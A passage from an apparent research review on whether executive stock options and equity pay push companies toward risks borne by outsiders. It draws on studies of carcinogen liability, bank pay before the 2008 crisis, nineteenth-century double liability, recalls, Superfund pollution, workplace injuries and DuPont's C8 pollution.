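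Gormley and colleagues studied what happens when scientists discover that a chemical causes cancer after a company's workers have already been exposed to it. The company then faces possible lawsuits and regulation over exposure it can no longer undo. They used additions to an official American list of carcinogens in five years between 1985 and 2004 to identify 143 companies in industries where this had happened. They compared these with 341 companies in the same broad industries that had no observed exposure to the newly listed chemicals. A typical liability came to about 5% of a company's assets, enough to raise the median probability of financial distress 30-fold. The variance of the exposed companies' shares rose by about 60%.

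Boards and executives reacted at once. Compared with the unexposed companies, the vega of the CEO's annual pay fell by about $7,600 and its delta by about $12,900. CEOs also exercised over $1 million more in options, which reduced their exposure. But annual pay is a small part of what most CEOs have accumulated, and the fall in the vega of their total holdings did not become statistically significant until the sixth year. For the first few years, therefore, CEOs had incentives that their boards had largely created before anyone knew about the new danger.

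A CEO's vega, which measures how much her wealth rises when the company's stock becomes more volatile, predicted her response. A vega one standard deviation higher was associated with a 50% larger increase in the variance of stock returns. CEOs with a high vega reduced debt less, stockpiled less cash, and made smaller cuts to research. They were also less likely to buy unrelated businesses to spread the risk.

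The exposure data describe whole industries and come from a survey completed in 1983, so some companies counted as exposed may never have used the chemical. This error would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. A greater worry is that a CEO's earlier vega might reflect her own attitude to risk. Gormley and colleagues reply that boards have reason to give the most cautious CEOs more convex pay to counteract their caution, which would weaken the measured effect. The findings also hold after controlling for the CEO's age and tenure and the company's financial weakness. They remain the best evidence that vega affects what executives do after a disaster becomes more likely, but they don't prove that it makes executives create the danger.

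A company with more debt and less cash has less to pay people who were exposed to a hazard and win in court. Gormley and colleagues measured the company's finances rather than victims' compensation, but their results suggest that convex pay can make a company less able to pay court judgments, even when the pay has no effect on the original hazard.

### Why the answers differ

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different effects. Shue and Townsend estimate what happens when a board grants more options, which raises vega and delta together. Coles and colleagues try to isolate the effect of vega. Hayes and colleagues examine what happens when boards replace options with other awards. Granting more options could increase risk-taking even if replacing them has little effect, particularly when the new awards are also convex.

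The measure of incentives is also imperfect. *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* points out that the usual vega counts only an executive's options. It leaves out her shares, which resemble options when the company is heavily indebted, and her inside debt, which is pay the company still owes her, such as an unsecured pension. A measure that includes all three explains companies' risk choices better. If the usual vega is a poor measure, many estimates based on it are probably too small, and some real effects will go undetected.

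The failure to find an effect after 2005 should be given less weight than the positive results. It comes from a comparison without a control group, and two later papers that added a control group found that companies became more cautious. The positive results come from several quite different settings, and no single flaw would explain them all. They still don't provide a reliable estimate of the effect when a company makes a very large grant, or when a founder's existing holdings are much larger than anything the board could add.

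### Which risks change?

The evidence is most consistent for debt. Coles and colleagues, Shue and Townsend, and Gormley and colleagues all find that companies carry more debt when their executives have more options or a higher vega. The results for research spending are less consistent. Coles and colleagues find higher spending and Gormley and colleagues find smaller cuts, but Shue and Townsend can't detect a clear change. Timing may be one reason, because a company can borrow within weeks, while a new research programme may take years to affect its risk. Tests that cover only the year after a grant will pick up the borrowing first.

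Armstrong and Vashishtha's data also supported their theory that options lead executives to favour risks they can hedge in their own portfolios. They estimated each company's risk from the returns of the industries it operated in. Companies whose CEOs had a higher vega had more market-wide risk, but not more company-specific risk. The researchers then compared the business each company acquired with others it could have acquired. CEOs with a high vega chose targets that added market-wide risk.

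However, this method wouldn't detect a chemical company skipping maintenance at a plant, because the company's line of business, and so its estimated risk, would stay the same. The absence of a link between vega and company-specific risk is therefore weak evidence about safety. That finding is also disputed, since *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* found that both kinds of risk fell after 2005.

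Volatility also does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. The launch gives shareholders an average of 108, with a standard deviation of 36. Another project might give them a 90% chance of 96 and a 10% chance of 216. Its average and standard deviation are the same, but its rare outcome is a large gain, while the launch's is ruin. A study that measured risk by volatility would rate the two projects as equally risky.

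*Swinging for the Fences* (Sanders and Hambrick, 2007) found that CEOs with large option holdings invested more and produced more extreme results, with big losses outnumbering big gains. This fits the concern that options encourage risk by protecting executives from the worst outcomes. Boards did not assign the options at random, however, so the options may not have caused these results. The study also measured losses to the company, not to third parties.

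### Volatility is not harm to outsiders

Share volatility does not measure harm to outsiders. If a failed launch caused ten times as much harm, the standard deviation for shareholders would stay at 36 because limited liability caps their losses, but outsiders' average loss after compensation would rise from 40 to 490.

Volatility can also rise without any change in how a company runs its factories. Nearly half of the effect Shue and Townsend found comes from borrowing, which is a concern for lenders but doesn't make an accident more likely.

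Share-price volatility can also miss the risk of rare disasters, because most companies that run such a risk get through the year without an accident. Shue and Townsend measured volatility for at most 12 months after each grant. If investors didn't know about a hazard and nothing went wrong in that time, the hazard would not have affected the share price. Their first test uses 3,692 annual observations of CEOs. A disaster that happens to one company in a thousand each year would appear in them about four times, far too few to tell whether options had doubled its frequency. To find out whether pay affects such harm, researchers have to count harmful events directly, such as bank failures, product recalls or toxic releases.

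## What did bankers do when depositors and taxpayers bore the losses?

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people, so a failed bank can leave losses far larger than its shareholders' investment. In the United States, if a failed bank cannot repay its insured depositors, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, pays them up to $250,000 each. In 2008, the government also put taxpayers' money into banks that were still open, through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Bankers have therefore long made decisions while others stood to bear some of the losses, which is the situation that worries critics of equity pay.

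### A thin slice of the bank

*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann 2010) argues that bank shares amount to a highly leveraged bet on the bank's assets. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses but not their gains. Insured depositors have no reason to move their money when the bank takes more risk. Executives hold shares or options, so they benefit from the same gains as shareholders and the same protection from large losses. Supervisors try to restrain executives but know less about the bank's risks than the executives do. If this is true, executives have reason to take some risks that reduce the bank's total value.

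Bebchuk and Spamann separate critics' usual complaint about bankers' pay, that it rewards short-term results, from the problem of risks whose losses fall on depositors and taxpayers. Forcing executives to keep their shares for years could stop them from taking risks that hurt long-term shareholders, but it would not stop risks that help shareholders at the expense of depositors and taxpayers.

A draft of the article, attached to *Written Testimony Submitted by Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk* (Bebchuk, 2009), illustrates the argument with a bank that has $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and $10 of shareholders' capital. The bank can make a bet with an equal chance of losing $20 or gaining *X*. The bet raises the bank's average value only if *X* is more than $20. But shareholders can lose only $10, so they favour the bet whenever *X* is more than $10.

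Large American banks add further layers of debt. A holding company typically owns the bank, both borrow from bondholders, and the executives receive shares in the holding company. In the draft's example, the $10 of capital consists of $4 from the bank's bondholders, $2 from the holding company's bondholders and only $4 from shareholders. The table shows what happens if the bet could gain just $6.

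| | Bank's assets | Available for depositors | Bank's bondholders | Holding company's bondholders | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 100 | 90 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bet succeeds | 106 | 90 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Bet fails | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet, on average | 93 | 85 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

On average, shareholders gain $1 from the bet, but bondholders lose $3 and the FDIC, which has to make up the shortfall in deposits, loses $5, for a net loss of $7. An executive who holds only options that settle at once, with an exercise price equal to the current share price, has nothing to lose and would accept the bet for any positive *X*.

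Shareholders also don't care how much more the bank loses once they have been wiped out. In another example from the draft, the bank with $10 of capital chooses between two strategies. The safer one has a 90% chance of gaining $2 and a 10% chance of losing $10, for an average gain of $0.80. The riskier one has a 90% chance of gaining $3 and a 10% chance of losing $50, for an average loss of $2.30. Shareholders lose only their $10 if either strategy fails, so they expect to gain $0.80 from the safer one and $1.70 from the riskier one.

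These calculations assume that the executive cares only about averages. Suppose she has logarithmic utility and owns shares in the holding company. If her other savings are worth as much as her shares, she accepts the original bet, with its possible loss of $20, when *X* is more than $8. If her other savings are worth only a tenth as much as her shares, she refuses unless *X* is more than $44, which means turning down some bets that would raise the bank's average value. If they are worth a quarter as much, her dislike of risk exactly cancels the effect of limited liability, and she accepts only when *X* is more than $20. The argument shows that shareholders' interests are a poor guide for a bank, but whether a particular CEO will gamble depends on how much of her wealth is at stake.

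### The dispute over 2008

After the crisis, many critics blamed pay that had given bankers different interests from their shareholders. If they were right, banks whose CEOs stood to gain or lose more from changes in the share price should have done better. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 large American banks, including investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. They compared each CEO's incentives at the end of 2006 with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

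They found instead that a bank's return was 9.6 percentage points lower when its CEO's delta (on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for the bank's size, earlier returns and ratio of book value to market value. Vega did not predict worse returns, and neither did cash bonuses once the controls were included.

The CEOs had a great deal to lose. Their shares and options were worth a median of $35.6 million, about eight times annual pay for the typical CEO. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman about $912 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz estimate that the average CEO lost $31.5 million on shares by the end of 2008, although the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares, and a search of insider-trading records found no transactions that hedged against a fall. Fahlenbrach and Stulz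 infer that most CEOs did not see the crash coming and had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders.

This is strong evidence against the idea that CEOs knew a crash was near and quietly got out, but much weaker evidence against Bebchuk and Spamann's theory. Their theory predicts that CEOs who think like shareholders will accept some bets that are bad for the bank as a whole, and such bets often fail. In the table, an executive paid in shares takes the bet and loses her entire holding half the time. Her loss doesn't show that the bet was against her own interests when she took it, or that she would have taken it if she had also been responsible for the depositors' $10.

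The link between delta and poor returns fits this theory but doesn't prove it, because the CEOs' holdings weren't assigned at random. The percentage of the bank that a CEO owned, another reasonable measure of alignment, had no statistically significant link with returns. The study also measured shareholders' losses, while the theory concerns losses passed on to others. The study found no effect of vega, but that isn't decisive either, because the researchers counted only options. They acknowledge that this may understate the incentive to take risk at banks, where the shares themselves behave like options.

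Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) object in *The Wages of Failure* that counting only executives' losses in 2008 leaves out what they had already taken home. From 2000 to 2008, bonuses and share sales brought the top five executives at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion in cash and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. Both sums were well above the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of that period, so they gained overall even though their remaining shares became almost worthless.

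This evidence refutes the claim that the crash ruined these executives, but it doesn't show why they took the risks. Executives who receive shares every year will sell some at any company, if only to spread their savings. We also can't tell from two firms chosen because they collapsed whether executives at safer firms sold less.

Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, extended the count to the CEOs of 14 large institutions and added comparison groups. They describe how an executive could profit from a strategy that was bad for her shareholders. Suppose the strategy earns $500 million in five years out of six and loses $5 billion in the sixth. It loses an average of about $417 million a year. But if investors think the bad year would cost only $1 billion, they expect an average gain of $250 million a year, and the share price rises. An executive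 who knows how large the loss would be can sell her shares during the good years.

Between 2000 and 2008, the 14 institutions' CEOs sold $3.47 billion of their own companies' shares and bought $36 million on the open market. Exercising options cost them $1.66 billion, and they received $891 million in salary and bonuses. Bhagat and Bolton put the CEOs' net cash gain at $2.66 billion. The CEOs had paper losses of $2.01 billion on their shares in 2008, which left them $649 million ahead as a group. Gains exceeded losses at 10 of the 14 institutions.

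The result depends heavily on the starting year, as the next table shows.

| Period | Cash from trades, salary and bonuses | Loss on shares in 2008 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | $2,662 million | $2,013 million | $649 million |
| 2002–2008 | $2,065 million | $2,013 million | $52 million |
| 2004–2008 | $1,601 million | $2,013 million | −$412 million |

Including salary and bonuses in the gains is also questionable, because the CEOs would have earned much of that money at a cautious bank. What they received should be compared with what they would have received without the dangerous strategy, which nobody can observe. The loss figures also leave out any fall in the value of the shares during 2007.

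The comparison groups offer somewhat better evidence. Over the whole period, the median CEO's net sales were worth 59.7% of initial shareholdings at the 14 large institutions, 17.6% at 49 lenders that later received TARP money, and 4.0% at 37 lenders that received none. Shareholders of the last group also earned significantly better returns. Bhagat and Bolton conclude that the largest banks' CEOs sold abnormally large amounts because they were taking risks that harmed long-term shareholders. But CEOs of giant banks may sell more simply because they receive more new shares relative to what they already own. The researchers also chose the 14 institutions for their part in the crisis, so that group's poor returns are unsurprising.

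The two sides disagree mainly about whether executives betrayed their shareholders. Evidence that executives sold their shares early would support that charge, and evidence that they kept them would count against it. But neither would show how executives would have behaved if their pay had also fallen when depositors and taxpayers lost money, so the dispute over 2008 leaves Bebchuk and Spamann's central claim largely untested.

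### Pay before the crash

A longer record of banks' decisions is a better test of vega than a single crisis. In *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks*, DeYoung, Peng and Yan (2013) studied large banks from 1994 to 2006. They found strong evidence that CEOs whose pay rewarded risk responded by choosing riskier business policies, especially in the second half of the period, when deregulation and new technology had given banks more ways to take risks.

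This need not contradict Fahlenbrach and Stulz, because a CEO with a high vega might choose riskier policies that happened not to be the ones that failed in 2008. Returns in a single crisis depend heavily on which bets went wrong, whereas a study of policies over 13 years can detect risk before it does damage. However, bank boards, like those of other companies, also adjusted pay to suit their plans. DeYoung and colleagues found that boards used pay to encourage CEOs to pursue new opportunities and, in other cases, moderated incentives that might have led to excessive risk. Their estimates are therefore open to the same doubts about cause and effect as those of Coles and colleagues.

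Mehran and Rosenberg, cited by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, found that banks granting their CEOs more options had more volatile assets but less debt. The extra capital would offset at least some of the added risk to depositors and the FDIC.

In the version of *Yesterday's Heroes* published in 2015, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman tested whether high pay at financial firms was compensation for risk rather than a cause of it. Firms that paid unusually well for their size also tended to be riskier, which many people took as proof that high pay had caused the risk. They measured each firm's risk by how volatile its shares had been many years earlier, so that recent pay could not have caused it, and found that firms that had been riskier in the past paid more later.

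High pay at the firms that crashed is therefore poor evidence that pay caused the crash. The firms may always have been in risky businesses, and their shareholders may have wanted that. Riskier firms had more institutional investors, who are better placed than small shareholders to influence pay. That makes it less likely that executives were simply taking advantage of powerless owners, but it should not reassure taxpayers, because investors who accept a risk may expect someone else to bear part of it.

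### Bankers with their own money at stake

Bankers in nineteenth-century New England allow a more direct test of the effect of limited liability, because some could lose more of their own wealth than others. Shareholders in American national banks then had double liability. If a bank failed, they could lose their original investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares, so bankers who owned shares had their private wealth at risk.

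Marriage laws determined how much of a household's wealth creditors could reach. Under the old rules, a woman's movable property generally became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could seize it. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's debts, but couples who had already married did not get the same protection. Two bankers doing the same job under the same banking laws could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

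*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference to study New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. When a long depression began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits. The effect was strongest among bankers with wealthy wives, whose households had gained the most protection.

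Youth alone would not explain why a wife's wealth made such a difference, though bankers who married under the new law would often have been younger and might have taken more risks anyway. Bolder men may have married richer women, but that would explain the result only if it were true mainly of those who married after the reforms. The study comes closer than any of the work on 2008 to showing that bankers take more risk when they have less to lose. It also examined the resulting harm to depositors, who had no federal insurance at the time.

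Double liability itself should have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the bank's shareholders supply all $10 of its capital. If their shares also have a face value of $10 and the bank loses $20, they lose their $10 and owe depositors another $10. They now bear the whole loss, so they refuse the bet unless *X* is more than $20. Double liability also changes their choice between the two strategies. The one with a 10% chance of losing $50 is now worth $0.70 to them on average, less than the $0.80 they expect from the safer one. They still prefer it to doing nothing, however, because depositors would bear $30 of the possible loss.

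*The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (Esty, 1998) compared American banks under different liability rules in the early twentieth century. Banks under stricter rules held less volatile assets and fewer risky investments. They were also less likely to add risk as their capital shrank, which is when shareholders with limited liability have the most reason to gamble. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that double liability restrained state banks in calm times, but found no such benefit during widespread financial distress.

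States did not choose their liability rules at random, and a state that adopted double liability may also have supervised its banks more strictly in other ways. This objection applies less to the evidence from marriages, which compares bankers under the same kind of banking regulation. Double liability also depends on shareholders being able to pay, and a general slump can ruin them along with their bank. Congress ended double liability for new national bank shares in 1933, in the same act that created federal deposit insurance, which moved more of the risk of failure from shareholders to the insurer.

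### How far outsiders resemble depositors

Neither bank depositors nor the victims of a failed launch make the company pay for the risk it imposes on them. The depositors don't need to because they are insured, and the victims have no contract through which they could. In both cases, executives who serve shareholders faithfully can still do harm.

The depositor, however, gets her money back. The loss passes to an insurer that knows it is exposed and has legal powers to protect itself. It can charge banks for cover. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a model by John, Saunders and Senbet in which the best premium depends on the CEO's pay contract. Supervisors can also require more capital or restrict a bank's lending, and since 2008 governments have regulated bankers' pay. The neighbours of a plant may have a safety regulator, but they often have no insurer, and the company may not have had to set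 money aside for them.

The possible losses differ too. Depositors cannot lose more than their deposits and the interest on them, and supervisors can read that total from the bank's accounts. The failed launch caused harm five times as large as the company's assets, and nothing in its accounts would have revealed this beforehand. (Banking crises also hurt outsiders, such as workers who lose their jobs at companies that never dealt with the failed bank. Deposit insurance does nothing for them directly.)

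Evidence from banks could understate or overstate the harm that executive pay causes at other companies that endanger outsiders. Supervision may have prevented some of the risks that bankers' pay encouraged, in which case similar pay would do more damage at an unsupervised company. But most companies have far less debt than a bank, so an ordinary fall in the value of their assets hurts shareholders long before it hurts anyone else. Their shareholders are in a similar position to a bank's only when the company could cause harm that is large compared with its assets.

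Bebchuk told Congress in 2009 that the government should regulate the structure of pay at banks and other financial firms whose failure would endanger the wider economy. At other listed companies, he thought it should only strengthen shareholders' rights and leave the terms of pay to shareholders and directors. That approach makes sense when shareholders bear nearly all the losses from a company's decisions. Stronger shareholder rights would not have helped the outsiders in the launch, because the shareholders expected to gain 8 and had every reason to use those rights to give the reluctant CEO her 2% of the shares.

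## Does equity pay lead to more harm to customers, workers and neighbours?

Outside banking, the harms researchers can measure include product recalls, workplace injuries and toxic emissions. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied recalls and argued that stock options make CEOs less cautious, which leads to more safety problems.

The companies studied came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and each had sales and assets of at least $10 million, according to a newspaper report quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group. The researchers calculated the average share of each CEO's pay that came from options over two years. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. According to a press account quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options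 from 25% to 75% of a CEO's pay raised the probability of a later recall by 35%. If that increase is relative, tripling the share of options would raise a 10% chance of a recall to 13.5%.

The link was weaker for founders and generally weaker for long-serving CEOs, according to a summary by NC State, a university in North Carolina. Both differences fit the theory, because a founder often owns so many shares that new options barely change her incentives, and a long-serving CEO may already hold many options. In Shue and Townsend's study, new grants had less effect on CEOs with large existing holdings of options. But founders may also care about a product that carries their name, whatever they are paid.

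The study's main weakness, as with much of the research on volatility, is that boards chose the pay. A young company that is short of cash may pay its CEO largely in options and also have untried products and too few people checking them. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company has to find and admit to a defect before it can recall a product. A CEO who hid bad test results would look safer than one who acted on them. The researchers did not examine restricted stock, so their result concerns options rather than equity pay in general.

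Options may also encourage misconduct unrelated to safety. Mendoza College of Business' *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, a newspaper column about the recall study, mentions research linking options to aggressive accounting. But misleading accounts mainly hurt a company's own investors and lenders, so this research is a poor guide to whether executives would endanger a plant's neighbours.

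### Emissions after a change in the law

The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a better test, because it changed who was liable for pollution without changing how executives were paid. Under a 1980 American law known as Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even ones that closed long ago. Clean-ups cost an average of $43 million each. If the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the EPA may pursue its parent company. Some federal appeal courts had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have done so. The ruling limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant, so it mattered most in regions where courts had used the broader tests.

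In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) found that subsidiaries with the new protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground, such as waste sent to landfill, by 5–9% relative to others over the five years after the ruling. Their 2020 working paper describes data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so neither a company-wide policy change nor a change in demand for one chemical would explain the result.

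The plants did not produce noticeably more or hire more people. They made about 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Plants that had no parent company, and so gained nothing from the ruling, did not change their behaviour. Emissions into air and water, which Superfund enforcement largely does not cover, showed no clear change. Investors seem to have welcomed the extra protection, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the oral arguments. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with poor credit scores, which were the most likely to be judgment-proof.

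This is good evidence that limited liability increases pollution. To test whether pay also mattered, Akey and Appel divided the listed parent companies by the average vega of their top executives in 1997, the year before the ruling. Emissions rose and pollution prevention fell at companies with vega above the median, while neither changed detectably at those below it. When they divided companies instead by delta, which measures how much executives' wealth depends on the share price, the two halves reacted alike. This similarity counts against blaming equity pay as a whole.

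The comparison by vega is much weaker evidence than the main result, because boards chose the vega. Akey and Appel also warn that the affected and unaffected plants differed in several ways within both the high-vega and low-vega halves. Dollar vega tends to be larger at big companies with big pay packages, so the split may partly reflect size. In one of the two comparisons for pollution prevention, the difference between high-vega and low-vega companies was not statistically significant.

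It is also unclear why executives with a high vega should have responded more. If an executive's options would be worthless after a disaster anyway, she gains little when the law reduces what the disaster would cost her company, while an executive with ordinary shares has more to gain. Akey and Appel's explanation is that executives with convex pay took on new risk to offset the risk that the court had removed. That is possible, and it fits Gormley and colleagues' findings on carcinogen liability. But theory doesn't clearly predict this result, so it needs to be confirmed in another setting before anyone relies on it.

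### Pressure on the whole company

Executives may also cut corners because the company is short of money, however it pays them. Safety equipment and training cost money now and prevent accidents later, so it is tempting to postpone them. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt relative to their assets. Rates also rose after cash flow declined and fell after it increased. Americans suffer more than 3.5 million workplace injuries and illnesses a year, at an estimated cost of $250 billion (Magelssen, 2016, *Study examines financing constraints' effect on workplace safety*).

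Shareholders do not necessarily profit from such cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Bad management could cause both the injuries and the lower value, but if injuries themselves reduce a company's value, an executive who owns shares has a reason to prevent them. Workers who know a job is dangerous can also demand higher wages or leave.

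Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans include covenants, promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more power over its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses increased after lenders gained this power, and attributes the increase to pressure to cut costs. But lenders also appear to reduce a company's pollution when it would cost them money. A 2008 court ruling involving the company Apex Oil made it harder for bankrupt companies to avoid paying to clean up certain chemicals, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that companies near bankruptcy that released those chemicals polluted less after the ruling.

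Earnings targets may create similar pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017) used workplace data from the federal safety regulator, as the public-health blog The Pump Handle recounts. Companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates should have been highest at companies that missed their forecasts if a lack of cash were the only cause, or at those that beat them comfortably if busy factories were. The more natural explanation is that managers close to a target pushed workers harder or spent less on safety to reach it.

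A manager might chase a profit target because her bonus depends on it, because her shares would fall if she missed it, or because she fears for her job. The injury pattern doesn't distinguish between these motives, so it is evidence that share-price pressure can endanger workers, but not that a different pay package would have protected them.

Workplaces can become more dangerous when what they produce becomes more valuable. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs more when each hour of production is worth more. When a mine received extra cash without that incentive to produce more, its injury rate fell, which is consistent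 with Cohn and Wardlaw's results.

These findings complicate any comparison between companies with different pay. Suppose a mining company pays its CEO in options and the price of copper doubles. Her options rise in value, and more miners get hurt. A researcher who didn't allow for the copper price could easily blame the options. Private-equity buyouts are another reason for caution. They usually add a lot of debt to a company and give its managers large shareholdings, yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell after buyouts, which they attribute to relief from the short-term pressure of the stock market.

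Pay can also affect safety by adding to financial pressure. Shue and Townsend found that companies borrowed slightly more after larger option grants. If that extra borrowing leads to more injuries, options endanger workers even when the CEO never thinks about safety, though one larger grant would probably have little effect this way. Controlling for debt when estimating the effect of options on injuries would exclude this indirect effect, but not controlling for it might lead a researcher to mistake the company's existing financial troubles for an effect of pay.

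The causal evidence is weaker here than for borrowing or share volatility. The study of recalls shows only a correlation, and the strongest evidence on emissions is about liability rather than pay. A more convincing test would use the pay schedules that Shue and Townsend studied to check whether recalls, injuries or emissions changed in the years when option grants jumped. It would need to follow many companies for a long time.

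### DuPont and C8

Some harm takes so long to appear that a study of the next few years would miss it. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs such a case from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. The chemical company DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into its surroundings.

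By 1984, DuPont's scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. The company had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects. It moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the local community. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found C8 in it.

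That May, the heads of nine business units met to consider whether to stop using C8, install an incinerator to reduce the emissions, or continue as before. The company's medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but DuPont continued as before and then more than doubled production. About 70,000 people were drinking the contaminated water. In 2012, an independent panel of scientists linked C8 to six conditions, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer.

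Shapira and Zingales calculate what each choice was worth in 1984. They put the profits from using C8 until 2013 at about $1.1 billion, the cost of building and running the incinerator at $18.8 million, and the cost to the neighbours' health at $369 million. The health figure is deliberately low, since it covers only the six conditions and leaves out all environmental damage. On these figures, installing the incinerator was clearly the best choice for everyone together.

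Shareholders, however, had to consider only what DuPont would eventually pay. A payment far in the future costs less than the same payment today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, less than five cents set aside in 1984 would grow to a dollar by 2017. The table applies that rate to the main payments.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
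|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Settlement with local residents, including a health study and medical monitoring | $457 million | $64 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the EPA for failing to disclose information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. The incinerator would therefore have saved shareholders money only if the chance of having to pay was above about 19%. If it was 10%, the expected payments came to $10 million, and the choices looked like this, in millions of 1984 dollars:

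| | Shareholders | Neighbours, after compensation | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue with an incinerator | 1,081 | 0 | 1,081 |
| Continue without one | 1,090 | −359 | 731 |

The table assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm and that every payment would have compensated the neighbours. On those assumptions, going without the incinerator gained shareholders about $9 million and cost the neighbours $359 million.

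Later settlements would not change the calculation much. If DuPont had paid a further $1 billion in 2024, that payment would have been worth only about $24 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have fallen from 19% to about 15%. The timing of the payments matters more. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if the original payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at any chance above 7.4%.

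DuPont caused some of the delay. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure to C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An in-house lawyer taught employees how to avoid leaving a written record of the chemical's effects. In 1994, executives who received a memo about those effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. The law made such secrecy easier, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted chemicals already in use from testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the EPA relied on manufacturers for that evidence.

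It is harder to establish whether the chance of paying really looked lower than 19% in 1984. Shapira and Zingales list four pieces of bad luck for DuPont. The neighbours found a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies. He obtained unguarded emails from DuPont's lawyer. A West Virginia court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The neighbours' lawyers spent settlement money on a very large health study, which established the link to disease. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

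That calculation gives the chance of only one route to a large payment. DuPont could have been caught in other ways, for example if a doctor had noticed a cluster of cancers or an employee had gone to the regulator. An employee of 3M, which supplied the chemical, did report concerns about it, and this led to the announcement that prompted the neighbours' lawyer to investigate. The chance that DuPont would have to pay must therefore have been higher than the chance of the exact sequence that occurred.

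Industry-wide reporting is more persuasive evidence. When the EPA offered chemical companies a partial amnesty in 1991, they submitted 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. So an executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected to keep a hazard secret. But the 19% figure also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, and including it would lower the break-even chance. Pollution was plausibly the profitable choice, but these figures don't prove it.

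DuPont could pay and eventually did, so it was not judgment-proof. But delay and secrecy protected its shareholders in much the same way that limited liability protects them in the launch. Even a far-sighted shareholder would prefer to go without the incinerator if the chance of having to pay was below 19%. The calculation assumes that she keeps her shares until 2017 and foresees every settlement.

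It is much less clear that pay influenced the decision. DuPont's executives held about 1.5 million options in 1984, and the maximum payout of the company's bonus plan depended on its earnings. They had good financial reasons to keep making Teflon, and giving up C8 would have put $100–200 million a year of Teflon profits at risk. But the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, at most 1% of those profits. Saving so little could hardly have made a noticeable difference to anyone's bonus or options. Perhaps the executives thought that installing it would draw attention to the hazard, or believed the memo from the meeting, which recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of C8 was not dangerous. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously chose to harm people, and no document showing that the CEO or the board took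 part in the decision.

Concern for their careers also gave the executives little reason for caution. By 2003, when the press began to cover C8 seriously, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched newspaper archives for the executives named in the internal documents and found that coverage of the scandal mentioned only the former chief medical officer, and not the business executives who had overruled his department.

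## Can deferral, clawbacks or debt-like pay make executives bear losses?

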